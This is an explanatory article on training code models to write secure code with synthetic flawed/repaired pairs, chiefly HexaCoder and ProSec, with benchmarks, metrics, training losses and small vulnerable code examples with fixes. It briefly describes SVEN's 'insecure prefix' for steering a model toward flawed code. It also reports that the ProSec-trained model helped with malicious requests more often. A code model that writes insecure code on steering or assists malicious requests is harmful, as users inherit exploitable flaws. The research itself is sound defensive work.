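# Training code models to write secure code with synthetic data, as in ProSec and HexaCoder

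## Insecure code from language models and how it is measured

A code model is a large language model used to write or complete code. Code models often produce programs that do what the user wanted but contain a security flaw. Since 2023, researchers have tried to reduce such flaws through further training, which requires many pairs of flawed and repaired code. Public software history contains few clean pairs, so *HexaCoder* (Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues, 2024) and *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) use synthetic data. Both have language models write the flawed code and the repairs, keep the repairs in which an automatic checker finds no flaw, and train code models on the resulting data.

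A small case shows what such a flaw looks like. Someone wants a web page that greets visitors by name, and a code model returns this Python handler, which uses the Flask web framework:

```python
@app.route("/hello")
def hello():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    return f"<p>Hello, {name}!</p>"
```

A visitor who opens the address with `name=Ana` sees a greeting to Ana, as intended. But the handler copies the name from the address into the page unchanged, so an attacker can replace the name with a script and send the link to someone else, whose browser will run the script as part of the site. Calling `escape(name)` in the last line fixes this by turning the script's angle brackets into harmless text.

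In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave a very similar task to GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Copilot ranked an unescaped greeting third among its suggestions and an escaped one fourth. Only 2 of its 21 programs for this task were vulnerable, but all 21 were vulnerable on another task, writing C code to list the contents of a folder that the user names. Across the whole study, about 40% of 1,689 programs were vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues explain that a language model produces the most likely continuation of the code before it, which may not be the best one, and that the public code Copilot was trained on contains many flaws.

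### Weaknesses, analysers and oracles

Security engineers classify such flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of more than 400 numbered types that the non-profit MITRE maintains. The flaw in the greeting page is CWE-79, cross-site scripting. Other types that come up often are CWE-78 (user input that ends up in an operating system command), CWE-89 (the same for database queries), CWE-22 (a file name that leads outside the permitted folder) and CWE-787 (writing past the end of a memory buffer). The catalogue is a tree of broad and specific types, so a single mistake can have several numbers. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a short piece of C code in which the user enters the length of a shopping list and the program reserves that much memory without checking the number. This is improper input validation (CWE-20) and also two narrower types. A negative number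 also causes an integer wraparound (CWE-190).

A static analyser looks for flaws by applying rules to code without running it. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, lets people write each rule as a query, and the standard Python set that Pearce and colleagues used covers 153 properties. For the greeting page, a CWE-79 rule has to find a path from something the visitor controls to the page's output, with no escaping on the way. Dynamic analysis runs the program and observes what it does, for instance when an attack input arrives. Hajipour and colleagues chose static analysis because it sorts its findings by CWE, and because the fragments that code models write are seldom complete programs that can be run and tested.

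The oracle is the method used to decide whether a piece of code counts as vulnerable. Xu and colleagues define theirs as a function that takes a code snippet and returns a list of CWEs, where an empty list means that the code follows secure practice. Under that definition, "secure" means that no rule matched, which is weaker than the ordinary sense of the word.

### What the main tests contain

Pearce and colleagues wrote their scenarios as unfinished programs, each stopping where a careless completion would introduce a particular weakness. They collected up to 25 completions per scenario and checked each only for that weakness, mostly with CodeQL and otherwise by hand. They did not check whether the code worked correctly, so a completion that updated a database record it should have deleted could still count as non-vulnerable. They also counted doubtful cases as non-vulnerable, including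 Copilot's top suggestion for the greeting page, which passed the name to a template that might or might not escape it.

Because people can write only so many scenarios by hand, CodeLMSec, an earlier project led by Hajipour, automatically searches for prompts that lead code models to produce a given weakness. It uses CodeQL to check the code they generate. *PurpCode* (2025) reports CodeLMSec results for five general-purpose models from 2025, with the share of secure code ranging from 57.8% (DeepSeek's R1) to 78.1% (Qwen3-32B).

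Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, built their tests from real software instead. They wrote a static analyser, the Insecure Code Detector, with 189 rules, and used it to search open-source projects for risky lines. Each risky line became a test in one of two ways. The code model either continues from the ten lines before it or follows an instruction that another language model wrote from the surrounding code. The detector then checks the answers, and the score is the share it does not flag. To check the detector itself, the team labelled 50 answers per language by hand. They found that 96% of its flags were right and that it caught 79% of the insecure answers. Seven models from 2023 wrote flagged code in 30% of cases on average. The models that were better at coding wrote it more often, and Bhatt and colleagues speculate that a model that learns more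 from its training data also learns more of the bad patterns in it. Xu and colleagues took their main security results from this test, which they call PurpleLlama.

An empty function would score perfectly on all three of these tests. To prevent this, *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) runs two sets of tests on the same program, one for functionality and one for security. The security tests check what happens when the program runs. A time limit catches a program that a crafted input can stall, and a memory checker reports any access outside a buffer. Every task comes with two working reference solutions, one secure and one insecure, to show that the flaw is both possible and avoidable. The task descriptions contain no hint about security.

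CodeSecEval, from Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) in *Toward Secure Code Generation*, follows a similar plan, with an average of 3.6 functional and 4.7 security tests per task and separate scores for each kind. Some tasks have requirements that no reader could infer from the task text. For example, one task consists of a function called `getPickleData`, an import of Python's `pickle` module and the instruction to return deserialised data, but the reference solution rejects pickled data and accepts only JSON, which the task never mentions. GPT-5 passed all the tests on 22% of tasks at its first attempt, and such requirements probably account for part of that low figure.

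The last test, HumanEval, measures utility, meaning how well a model does ordinary coding tasks, rather than security. Researchers use it to check that security training has not made a model worse at those tasks. Each problem gives a function's inputs and outputs, a description and some examples, and hidden tests check the answer. Most are small algorithmic puzzles. The sizes of HumanEval, CodeLMSec and CyberSecEval below come from a comparison by Wang and colleagues.

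| Test | Tasks | Weakness types | Oracle for security | Does it test whether the code works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | 89 scenarios in Python, C and the hardware language Verilog | 18 in the main set of 54 | CodeQL or manual review | No |
| CodeLMSec | 280 prompts in Python and C | 13 | CodeQL | No |
| CyberSecEval (PurpleLlama) | 1,916 tasks in eight languages | 50 | Insecure Code Detector | No |
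| CodeSecEval | 255 tasks in Python | 77 | Security tests | Yes |
| CWEval | 119 tasks in five languages | 31 | Security tests | Yes |
| HumanEval | 164 problems in Python | None | None | Yes |

### Three ways to score ten programs

Utility usually appears as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Drawing exactly k programs would give a noisy number. Researchers therefore draw a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and work out the chance that a random k of the n include at least one success:

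pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the result is an average over all problems. With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n.

The vulnerable code ratio is the share of generated programs that the oracle flags. The secure-and-functional rate is the share that pass their functional tests and also count as secure. Peng and colleagues extend this second measure to several attempts and call it func-sec@k. It uses the formula above, except that c is the number of programs that pass both the functional and the security tests.

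Suppose a model writes the greeting page ten times. Five programs greet the visitor and leave the name unescaped. Three greet the visitor and escape it. Two return a blank page. Then:

- pass@1 is 80%, because eight programs work;
- the vulnerable code ratio is 50%, so one could also call the output "50% secure", blank pages included;
- the secure-and-functional rate is 30%.

Allowing more attempts makes the model look better than it is for a user who takes the first answer. With k = 5, pass@5 is 100% and func-sec@5 is 92%, but that user still has only a 30% chance of getting code that is both correct and secure.

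Now suppose that after security training, the model produces blank pages instead of the five unsafe programs. The vulnerable code ratio falls from 50% to zero, but the secure-and-functional rate stays at 30% because blank pages are not functional. Pass@1 on this task drops to 30%. Measuring utility on HumanEval would not reveal this drop, because HumanEval has no web page tasks.

The most recent large study, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), uses the stricter count. It ran 32 models on CWEval, with 100 programs per task and no request for security in the prompt. For the newest flagship model tested in each family, the share of single attempts that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). These figures are not comparable with Copilot's 40%, which comes from different tasks and a different way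 of judging security. Within the study, newer models clearly write more code that both works and is secure.

Progress varies widely by weakness. For cross-site scripting, the share of working programs that were insecure fell to zero for OpenAI's flagship but stayed at the maximum for Qwen's models through three generations. Log injection (CWE-117), where an attacker forges log entries by inserting line breaks, remains in almost every model's output. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found that some flaws returned in newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro reintroduced a code injection flaw that its predecessor had almost eliminated.

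### Fine-tuning, LoRA and preference optimisation

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the simplest form, each example pairs a task with a good answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each successive token (a word or part of a word) of the answer more probable.

A model has billions of weights, and adjusting all of them takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hajipour and colleagues used for HexaCoder, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The model multiplies by W + BA instead of the original weight matrix W, where B and A are the added matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 8, and A is 8 by 4,096, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many.

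Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same task, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It suits security because a flawed program and its repair form such a pair. Two versions are direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a simpler variant, SimPO, which ProSec uses by default.

### From SVEN to SafeCoder

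SVEN, introduced by He and Vechev (2023) in *Large Language Models for Code*, was the first attempt to train for secure code in this way. They froze the model's weights and trained a prefix, a short sequence of vectors that sits in the model's internal state ahead of the user's prompt and influences everything the model computes afterwards. The prefix adds about 0.1% to the model's parameters. They trained one prefix for secure code, and a second for insecure code to find out how insecure an attacker could make a model's output.

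Their data were 803 pairs of functions from GitHub, before and after a security fix, for nine CWEs. They checked the pairs by hand, because commits that claim to fix a vulnerability often contain unrelated edits or fix nothing. The training objective rests on the observation that only the code a fix changes bears on security. It has three terms:

L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL

L_LM and L_CT apply to the changed code. L_LM raises the probability of secure code under the secure prefix and of insecure code under the insecure prefix, while L_CT widens the contrast between the two prefixes. L_KL applies to the unchanged code and penalises departures from the original model's predictions, which protects utility. The weights w_CT and w_KL balance the three losses.

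In scenarios of the Pearce type, with programs checked by CodeQL, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, from 59.1% to 92.3%, while the insecure prefix lowered it to 36.8%. HumanEval scores hardly changed. He and Vechev also tried a dataset about 19 times larger without the manual checks, and it gave worse results for both security and functional correctness.

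*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which applies the idea to instruction tuning, the stage of fine-tuning in which a model learns to follow requests. SafeCoder mixes security fixes into an ordinary instruction dataset and trains on the ordinary examples as usual. On a security example, training raises the probability of the tokens that the fix added and lowers the probability of those it removed. Each removed token incurs a penalty of −log(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gives it. If a fix lengthens an encryption key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits, the model trains only on the number. Across six models, the share of generated programs that were secure rose from roughly 60% to roughly 90%, while pass@1 on HumanEval fell by one to three points.

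The results also depended heavily on the training data. When He and colleagues trained on SVEN's pairs alone, without their newly collected fixes, the smallest model, StarCoder-1B, reached 74.1% instead of 92.1%. Models showed no consistent gain on weakness types that were absent from the training data. One rose from 57.7% to 67.4%, another fell from 61.4% to 57.4%, and two barely changed. If training on one weakness does little for the others, a developer needs examples of every weakness that matters.

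Real examples of vulnerability fixes are very hard to collect. Jingxuan He and colleagues started with 145 million GitHub commits and filtered them by keyword and size of change, which left 150,000. CodeQL could analyse about 25,000 of these and confirmed that 1,211 (4.9%) had removed a vulnerability. Two CWEs dominated this set, and after rebalancing and cleaning, 465 examples remained across 23 CWEs and six languages. Hajipour and colleagues point out that only 13 of these are C and C++ examples of CWE-787, which topped MITRE's 2021 list of the most dangerous weaknesses.

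Xu and colleagues attribute the scarcity to programmers avoiding most insecure code before they commit anything, so it never enters the public record. Another likely cause is that many fixes could not be verified automatically. Five out of six candidate commits dropped out because CodeQL could not analyse the project, usually due to a missing library. At the same rate of success, the full 150,000 would have given about 7,000 fixes. Synthetic code helps with both problems, since a language model can write many flawed programs for any chosen CWE and keep them short enough for an analyser to process.

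Researchers disagree about how best to get secure code from language models. HexaCoder and ProSec train the model on synthetic pairs. Others would use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, or train it to reason about security before it answers, as in *PurpCode*. A third group leaves the weights unchanged, checks the code at generation time with an analyser or tests, and has the model repair what fails. Sceptics doubt that the reported gains are real, because an analyser can miss flaws, secured models may write less working code, and a reworded prompt may bring the old flaws back.

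## How HexaCoder trains on code repaired by a stronger model

Hajipour and colleagues developed HexaCoder at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany and published it in September 2024. They thought the training data behind SVEN and SafeCoder was too scarce and too laborious to extend. Most examples in both datasets also left out the import lines, which load the libraries a program uses. Secure code sometimes needs a library that the insecure version doesn't use. The greeting page, for instance, cannot call `escape` without importing it.

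Hajipour and colleagues object to training on secure code alone, without flawed counterparts, because such code is hard to collect, since someone has to confirm that it is secure, and because a model trained on it might still write flawed code. The second objection applies to any training method, including theirs.

HexaCoder trains on synthetic pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. A teacher model, stronger than most of the models being trained, writes the repairs. After training, HexaCoder has the model choose a program's imports before it writes the rest of the code.

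### From flawed program to training pair

The pipeline covers eleven weakness types in Python and C, nine of which were on MITRE's 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes flawed programs. Its prompt contains a few examples of code with the chosen weakness, and the model produces more of the same kind. This technique is known as few-shot prompting.
2. CodeQL analyses each program. If it does not find the intended weakness, the program drops out.
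3. GPT-4, the teacher model, receives the program with a report on its flaws and writes a repaired version.
4. CodeQL analyses the repaired version. If it finds no vulnerability, the two versions become a vulnerable and fixed pair.

To save computation, Hajipour and colleagues reused 2,042 flawed programs from the CodeLMSec project instead of generating new ones. Three older models had written these programs: GPT-3.5, OpenAI's Codex and a version of CodeGen with 6 billion parameters.

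The repair prompt lists every flaw that CodeQL found, with its CWE type, line number and CodeQL's description. For cross-site scripting, the description warns against writing user input directly to a web page. These descriptions cover what is wrong but not how to fix it, so the team added a hint for each weakness, adapted from MITRE's catalogue and the documentation of Semgrep, another static analyser. Some hints are general, such as the advice to escape output, while others give the exact fix. For command injection, the hint is to set `shell=False`, which stops Python from passing a command through the system shell. GPT-4 gets one attempt per program and has to explain the flaws before it repairs them, because early trials succeeded more often in that order.

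According to CodeQL, GPT-4 repaired 1,776 of the 2,042 programs (87%). It did much better in Python (1,414 of 1,519) than in C (362 of 523). The resulting pairs are spread unevenly across vulnerability types, with 348 for path traversal and only 21 for improper input validation. The original paper lists 102 C programs under CWE-119, a broad type of memory error that is not among the eleven types. Hajipour's doctoral thesis, *AI Code Generation Models* (2024), which includes the project, corrects the label to integer overflow (CWE-190).

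Hajipour and colleagues measured what the report and the hint contribute by having GPT-4 repair 30 flawed programs for each of five weaknesses under three conditions. GPT-4 repaired 42.66% of the programs with no report, 63.33% with CodeQL's report, and 83.99% with both the report and the hint. Adding the hint helped most for command injection, where the number of repaired programs rose from 13 to 22 out of 30.

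The gain from the report is harder to interpret than the gain from the hint. Without a report, GPT-4 had an instruction to repair any vulnerability in the program, but no indication that there was one. Some of the improvement from 43% to 63% may therefore come from the information that the program was vulnerable, rather than from the report's details.

### An integer overflow and the masked loss

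One of the repaired programs is a C function that reads a whole number from the user and doubles it. Shortened and with simpler names, it looks like this:

```c
int double_input(void) {
    int n = 0;
    scanf("%d", &n);
    n *= 2;
    return n;
}
```

On most computers, an `int` can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. If the user enters 1,500,000,000, the doubled value does not fit, and the function will typically return −1,294,967,296. A program that used this result as a price or a buffer size would then be working with a negative number. GPT-4's repair, without its error messages, comes to this:

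```c
#include <limits.h>

int double_input(void) {
    int n = 0;
    if (scanf("%d", &n) != 1) {
        exit(EXIT_FAILURE);
    }
    if (n > INT_MAX / 2 || n < INT_MIN / 2) {
        exit(EXIT_FAILURE);
    }
    n *= 2;
    return n;
}
```

The new import, `limits.h`, defines the largest and smallest values an `int` can hold. The function now stops if doubling would produce a value outside that range. It also checks that the user entered a number.

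HexaCoder trains only on the code that the repair changed, using a masked loss that Hajipour and colleagues took over from SVEN and SafeCoder:

L = − Σ m_t · log P(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t in the repaired program, and P(x_t | x_<t) is the probability the model assigns to that token given all the earlier ones. The mask m_t is 1 if the repair inserted or replaced the token, and 0 otherwise. Python's `difflib` module finds these changes by comparing the original and repaired programs token by token.

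In the example, the mask is 1 for the line that imports `limits.h` and for the overflow check, and 0 for `n *= 2`. Suppose the model initially gives a probability of 0.05 to the `if` that opens the overflow check. That token adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the token adds about 0.5. The token `*=` adds nothing, whatever its probability. The model still reads the unchanged tokens as context, so it learns to write the check in the right place, after the code that reads the number and before the line that doubles it.

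This loss is simpler than the ones it comes from because it lacks SVEN's penalty on unchanged code and SafeCoder's penalty on removed tokens. HexaCoder uses the flawed program only to compute the mask, so if a repair just deletes a dangerous line, the mask is all zeros and the model learns nothing from it. To preserve utility, HexaCoder relies on the mask and on LoRA, which Hajipour and colleagues chose partly because earlier studies had found that it makes models forget less.

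GPT-4's repair also changes what the function does. Given a number that is too large, the original returns a wrong result, while the repaired version shuts down the whole program. That is reasonable here, but the pipeline runs no tests to distinguish reasonable changes from harmful ones. Hajipour and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 might alter a program's functionality or even return empty code. They say that they discard empty outputs, that GPT-4 typically makes one or more changes aimed at the flaw, and that the trained models keep their utility. The last point is only indirect evidence, because they measured utility by having the trained models solve HumanEval's programming problems, which does not show how many of the 1,776 repaired programs still work.

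### Choosing the imports first

While repairing the flawed programs, GPT-4 often added imports, as it did with `limits.h`. A code model that completes a half-written file usually has no chance to do this, because the imports are at the top and the model continues from the bottom. HexaCoder gets around the problem with two-step generation:

1. The target model sees only the existing imports and writes up to 20 more tokens. HexaCoder keeps any new imports and discards everything else.
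2. HexaCoder inserts the new imports at the top of the file. The model then reads the whole file and writes up to 180 tokens of code.

The total of 200 tokens matches the limit for the models that HexaCoder competes with.

In one example, the file contains the start of a function that receives an XML document from a visitor and converts it to text. XML documents can contain references to outside files, and an insecurely configured parser will fetch those files from the server and include them in its output (CWE-611). In the first step, the trained model adds an import for `XMLParser`. In the second, it uses it to create a parser with such references switched off, instead of using the default.

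Hajipour and colleagues tested each part's contribution on CodeGen-350M, their smallest model, with the Python prompts from CodeLMSec. The original model produced 281 flagged programs. Fine-tuning reduced the number to 174, and adding two-step generation reduced it to 81. Without the fine-tuning, two-step generation raised the original model's count slightly, to 291, but lowered the SVEN version's from 258 to 199. The team's explanation is that a model has to learn which imports go with secure code from complete examples, and many of SVEN's examples lack those imports.

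The totals hide large differences between weaknesses:

| Flagged Python programs, CodeGen-350M | Original model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 93 | 88 | 35 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 50 | 3 | 6 |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 33 | 5 | 13 |
| XML external entities (CWE-611) | 31 | 4 | 14 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 22 | 23 | 0 |
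| Code injection (CWE-94) | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Weaknesses outside the list | 15 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 281 | 174 | 81 |

Fine-tuning alone almost eliminated path traversal, but it doubled command injection and hardly affected cross-site scripting. Choosing the imports first eliminated three weaknesses, including command injection, though it undid part of the improvement on log injection and XML. The full method works well on this test, but training on the repairs accounts for only about half of the reduction in weaknesses. Someone who used the fine-tuned model without choosing the imports first would not get the rest.

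Hajipour and colleagues also note that the model may import libraries the program never uses, because the prompt in the first step doesn't include the program's purpose. They suggest deleting unused imports afterwards. They also tried including the rest of the file in that prompt, but this reduced vulnerabilities less than leaving it out.

The first step can also miss an import that the program needs. In another of the paper's examples, the prompt is an unfinished web page handler. It creates a Flask application without importing `Flask`. The first step correctly adds `escape` to the imports but does not add `Flask`, so the program as printed would crash on its third line.

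### Results on four models

The main experiments used four models: CodeGen with 350 million and 2 billion parameters, InCoder with 6 billion, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 with 16 billion. Only the DeepSeek model was a strong coder. The other three solved fewer than 30% of HumanEval's problems, given ten attempts at each. Hajipour and colleagues generated five programs for each CodeLMSec prompt and 15 for each Pearce scenario, then counted those in which CodeQL found any weakness, including types outside the training list. The HexaCoder rows combine fine-tuning and two-step generation. There was no SVEN version of the DeepSeek model to compare with.

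| Model | Version | Flagged, CodeLMSec | Flagged, Pearce scenarios | HumanEval pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | Original | 348 | 182 | 9.9% |
| | SVEN | 323 | 135 | 8.9% |
| | HexaCoder | 105 | 55 | 8.4% |
| CodeGen-2B | Original | 456 | 220 | 22.4% |
| | SVEN | 368 | 141 | 20.8% |
| | HexaCoder | 65 | 58 | 21.7% |
| InCoder-6B | Original | 473 | 183 | 27.7% |
| | SVEN | 457 | 134 | 27.2% |
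| | HexaCoder | 215 | 77 | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | Original | 522 | 186 | 70.5% |
| | HexaCoder | 117 | 62 | 72.0% |

These results are counts, so they are hard to compare with other studies. If HexaCoder used all 280 CodeLMSec prompts, each model generated 1,400 programs, and the vulnerable code ratio fell from about 33% to 5% for CodeGen-2B and from about 37% to 8% for DeepSeek's model.

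HexaCoder beat SVEN on both security tests for every model where the comparison was possible. Part of its lead comes from two-step generation, which the SVEN models in this table did not use. In a fairer comparison on CodeGen-350M, HexaCoder had 174 flagged Python programs to SVEN's 258 when both used one-step generation, and 81 to 199 when both used two-step generation. HexaCoder's training is therefore better on this test even without the change in generation. Hajipour and colleagues did not compare HexaCoder with SafeCoder.

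The same few-shot technique produced both the training data and the CodeLMSec prompts, so a model might do well on the test because the prompts resemble its training examples. To guard against this, HexaCoder removed any program that shared a function name or more than 75% of tokens with a test prompt. The Pearce scenarios are a better check because people wrote them by hand for a different project. The number of flagged programs fell by 58% to 74% on these scenarios, compared with 55% to 86% on CodeLMSec, so most of the improvement evidently does not depend on test prompts resembling the training data.

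HexaCoder uses CodeQL both to select its training data and to evaluate its results, so those results may depend on the tool. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) cites HexaCoder as an example of the risks of relying on a single analyser. Hajipour and colleagues accept that static analysers are only approximate, but defend CodeQL as one of the best freely available tools, with rules for a wide range of weaknesses.

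Changes in utility were small. On HumanEval, CodeGen-350M dropped from 9.9% to 8.4%, slightly below its SVEN version, and CodeGen-2B dropped from 22.4% to 21.7%. The two larger models improved by about 1.5 points each. A 1.5-point difference is two or three problems out of 164, too few to show that the training harmed the smallest model or helped the largest.

### Where the training did not help

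Training did not reduce some weaknesses, even though the data covered them. On CodeLMSec, InCoder produced 89 programs vulnerable to cross-site scripting after training, compared with 85 before, despite 176 training pairs for that weakness. On the Pearce scenarios, DeepSeek's model produced 13 integer overflows after training, compared with none before, despite 102 pairs like the doubling function.

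In one such failure, DeepSeek's model wrote 19 programs with improper input validation on CodeLMSec after training, up from 15 before. Hajipour and colleagues suggest that 21 training pairs were too few. But InCoder trained on the same pairs and went from 16 such programs to 5, so the number of examples cannot be the whole explanation.

For weaknesses outside the list of eleven, the results are mixed. CodeQL can detect 29 types in Python and 35 in C and C++, and the team counted all the others together:

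| Flagged for other weaknesses, before → after | CodeLMSec, Python | CodeLMSec, C/C++ | Pearce, Python | Pearce, C/C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 15 → 11 | 8 → 8 | 28 → 30 | 1 → 1 |
| CodeGen-2B | 17 → 4 | 9 → 4 | 17 → 17 | 13 → 22 |
| InCoder-6B | 12 → 30 | 4 → 15 | 38 → 34 | 2 → 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 30 → 18 | 5 → 0 | 41 → 7 | 5 → 2 |

CodeGen-2B produced fewer programs with these weaknesses on CodeLMSec, but on the Pearce scenarios its Python count stayed at 17 and its C/C++ count rose from 13 to 22. InCoder got worse on three of the four sets. Across both tests, the combined total for the three smaller models rose from 164 such programs to 184, while the total for DeepSeek's model fell from 81 to 27. Perhaps a more capable model generalizes better from the same examples, but one model is not enough to establish that. The smaller models' results are consistent with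 Jingxuan He and colleagues' finding with SafeCoder that training on some weaknesses brought no consistent gain on others.

Hajipour and colleagues argue that HexaCoder is easy to extend because its few-shot technique needs only a few examples of a new weakness to produce many more. This is an advantage over searching through GitHub commits, but they leave testing such an extension to future work. Adding a weakness also requires an analyser that can detect it, because the pipeline uses one to check both the flawed program and the repair. They list HexaCoder's restriction to Python and C/C++ as another limitation and suggest adding JavaScript, PHP and Go next.

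### A later comparison on newer models

In *GoodVibe*, Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared HexaCoder with their own method on six newer models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Their method retrains only the small part of a model that most influences its judgments about security. They checked the generated code with a small language model that they had trained to label code as safe or unsafe, so the results do not depend on CodeQL.

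| Average share of programs judged secure | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 35.1% | 59.3% |
| SafeCoder | 80.35% | 82.90% |
| GoodVibe | 87.50% | 76.00% |
| HexaCoder | 97.48% | 83.18% |

HexaCoder came first in both languages, though its lead over SafeCoder in Java is negligible. The result is more credible because it comes from the developers of a competing method. Thang and colleagues attribute part of HexaCoder's success to two-step generation, since extra imports can steer a model towards safer libraries, but they note that the two steps make the model more complicated to use.

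The test has a weakness. One example prompt, in C++, tells the model to copy a long string into a ten-character buffer using `strcpy`, which does not check lengths, and states that the string should cause a buffer overflow. A model can write secure code for this prompt only by ignoring part of it. If many of the prompts are like this, the original models' low scores partly reflect how closely they followed instructions.

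## How ProSec makes a model's own mistakes into training data

HexaCoder took its flawed programs from three older models and its repairs from GPT-4, so the models it trained were never trained on their own mistakes. This can waste training, because models make different mistakes, as Santos de Moura and colleagues found with cross-site scripting. A fixed collection of flaws will include some that the target model would never write and omit others that it writes often.

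ProSec takes its flawed code from the target model. Xu and colleagues, of Purdue University and Rutgers University, presented the method at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their approach, which they call proactive, gives a fully trained model tasks it is likely to get wrong, collects the resulting mistakes and trains the model to avoid them.

ProSec also addresses a practical problem with SafeCoder, which mixes security examples into instruction tuning. Developers now often follow instruction tuning with several more rounds of training, based on feedback from people or other models. To use SafeCoder on such a model, a developer would have to redo the instruction tuning and every round after it. Xu and colleagues argue that this is expensive and risks losing what the later rounds achieved. ProSec keeps all the earlier training and adds one stage of preference optimisation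 at the end.

### Writing tasks that invite a mistake

Ordinary coding tasks rarely expose a model's security flaws. Only about 0.7% of the tasks in a standard instruction dataset lead to code that the analyser flags, because many weaknesses arise only in particular kinds of program. For instance, a model can introduce a cross-site scripting flaw only when it writes code for the web.

ProSec therefore begins by creating vulnerability-inducing instructions, which are ordinary-sounding tasks that a careless programmer would complete insecurely. For each combination of a programming language and a CWE, it works as follows:

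1. A general-purpose language model explains the weakness and lists common programming scenarios in which it arises. For CWE-79 in Java, one such scenario is a web page that displays text from the user.
2. ProSec selects ordinary tasks that suit the language from an existing dataset. Xu and colleagues used the coding part of Infinity-Instruct, a public instruction dataset.
3. The general-purpose model combines each ordinary task with the scenarios to make a new task.
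4. ProSec groups similar tasks into clusters and keeps only the task at the centre of each cluster.

In the paper's main example, the ordinary task is to write a Java program that takes a string and finds the first character that does not repeat. The new task is to write a Java web application that does the same and displays the answer along with the original string. Displaying the original string could allow cross-site scripting. The task is reasonable, and a careful programmer could complete it safely.

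The model's scenarios lacked variety in early trials, so Xu and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and collected several answers to each query. They then used clustering to remove near-repeats. For each CWE, they cut 10,000 tasks to 2,000, at a cost of about 5 US dollars.

The prompt for the third step strictly requires each task to sound natural and to be something a programmer can complete in under 100 lines. The task must not mention the weakness, even in other words, or give advice about writing safe or unsafe code. Above all, it must not request a flaw, for example by telling the programmer to use inputs without validating them. The model drafts a task, checks whether it is natural, revises it if necessary, and then checks that it doesn't directly request vulnerable code.

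These rules affect what the target model learns. If a task told the programmer to skip validation, the secure answer would disobey the user, and training on it would reward the model for ignoring instructions. The C++ prompt in the GoodVibe comparison, which told the model to overflow a buffer, has this problem. In ProSec's tasks, a program can be secure and still do everything the user wanted. However, only the general-purpose model checks that its tasks follow the rules, so a few may still hint at the flaw.

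The new tasks lead to 25 times as much flagged code as ordinary ones. If that ratio applies to the 0.7% figure, about 17.5% of programs written for the new tasks would contain a flaw the analyser can find. Collecting 1,000 flawed programs would then take about 5,700 attempts instead of about 143,000.

Using only benign tasks also limits what ProSec can teach. *PurpCode* reports that ProSec made code more secure without reducing utility or making the model refuse harmless requests. But the ProSec model helped with malicious requests significantly more than other models did on a part of CyberSecEval that tests for this. This is unsurprising, because every training task is legitimate and both answers in every pair attempt some version of a legitimate program, so the model never sees an example in which refusing is the better choice.

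### The security set

ProSec next gives each new task to the target model several times and runs a static analyser on the answers. It returns each flagged program to the same model for repair, along with the original task and the analyser's findings. The repair prompt has the model explain why the analyser flagged the code, plan a fix for each finding and then write out the whole program without irrelevant changes. ProSec collects several repaired versions and keeps those that pass the analyser.

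The result is a set of triples (x_v, y_f, y_v). Here x_v is the vulnerability-inducing instruction, y_v is the vulnerable program and y_f is the fixed one. In symbols, where π is the target model and S(y) is the analyser's list of weaknesses in program y:

- y_v comes from π(y | x_v), with S(y_v) ≠ ∅
- y_f comes from π(y | x_v, y_v, l, c), with S(y_f) = ∅

The letters l and c stand for the programming language and the CWE. In the web application example, the two programs differ mainly in how they display the string:

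```java
// Vulnerable
out.write("In: " + input + "<br/>");

// Fixed
String safe = sanitize(input);
out.write("In: " + safe + "<br/>");
```

This method depends on the target model being able to repair vulnerabilities in its own code. Xu and colleagues observed that fully trained models often can, once they are told what is wrong. Only the prompt for y_f included the analyser's findings; the prompt for y_v did not. During preference optimisation, the model is given only the task x_v, with y_f as the preferred answer and y_v as the rejected one. It therefore learns to write the secure code without first being told about the vulnerability.

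This also means that the security set contains only flaws the model can already fix. If every repair fails the analyser's check, the task produces no training pair. ProSec can make better use of a model's existing security knowledge, but apart from the analyser's findings, it has no obvious way to supply knowledge the model lacks.

### Why unflagged code is not good enough

The target model answers each task several times, and some of its answers pass the analyser at the first attempt. ProSec could build the pairs more simply by using those as the preferred answers and skipping the repairs.

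Xu and colleagues rejected this option because a program can avoid a flaw by avoiding the task. In their example, the task is to write a Python program that lists the files in a directory. The obvious but insecure solution joins the user's input to a system command:

```python
os.system("ls -la " + directory)
```

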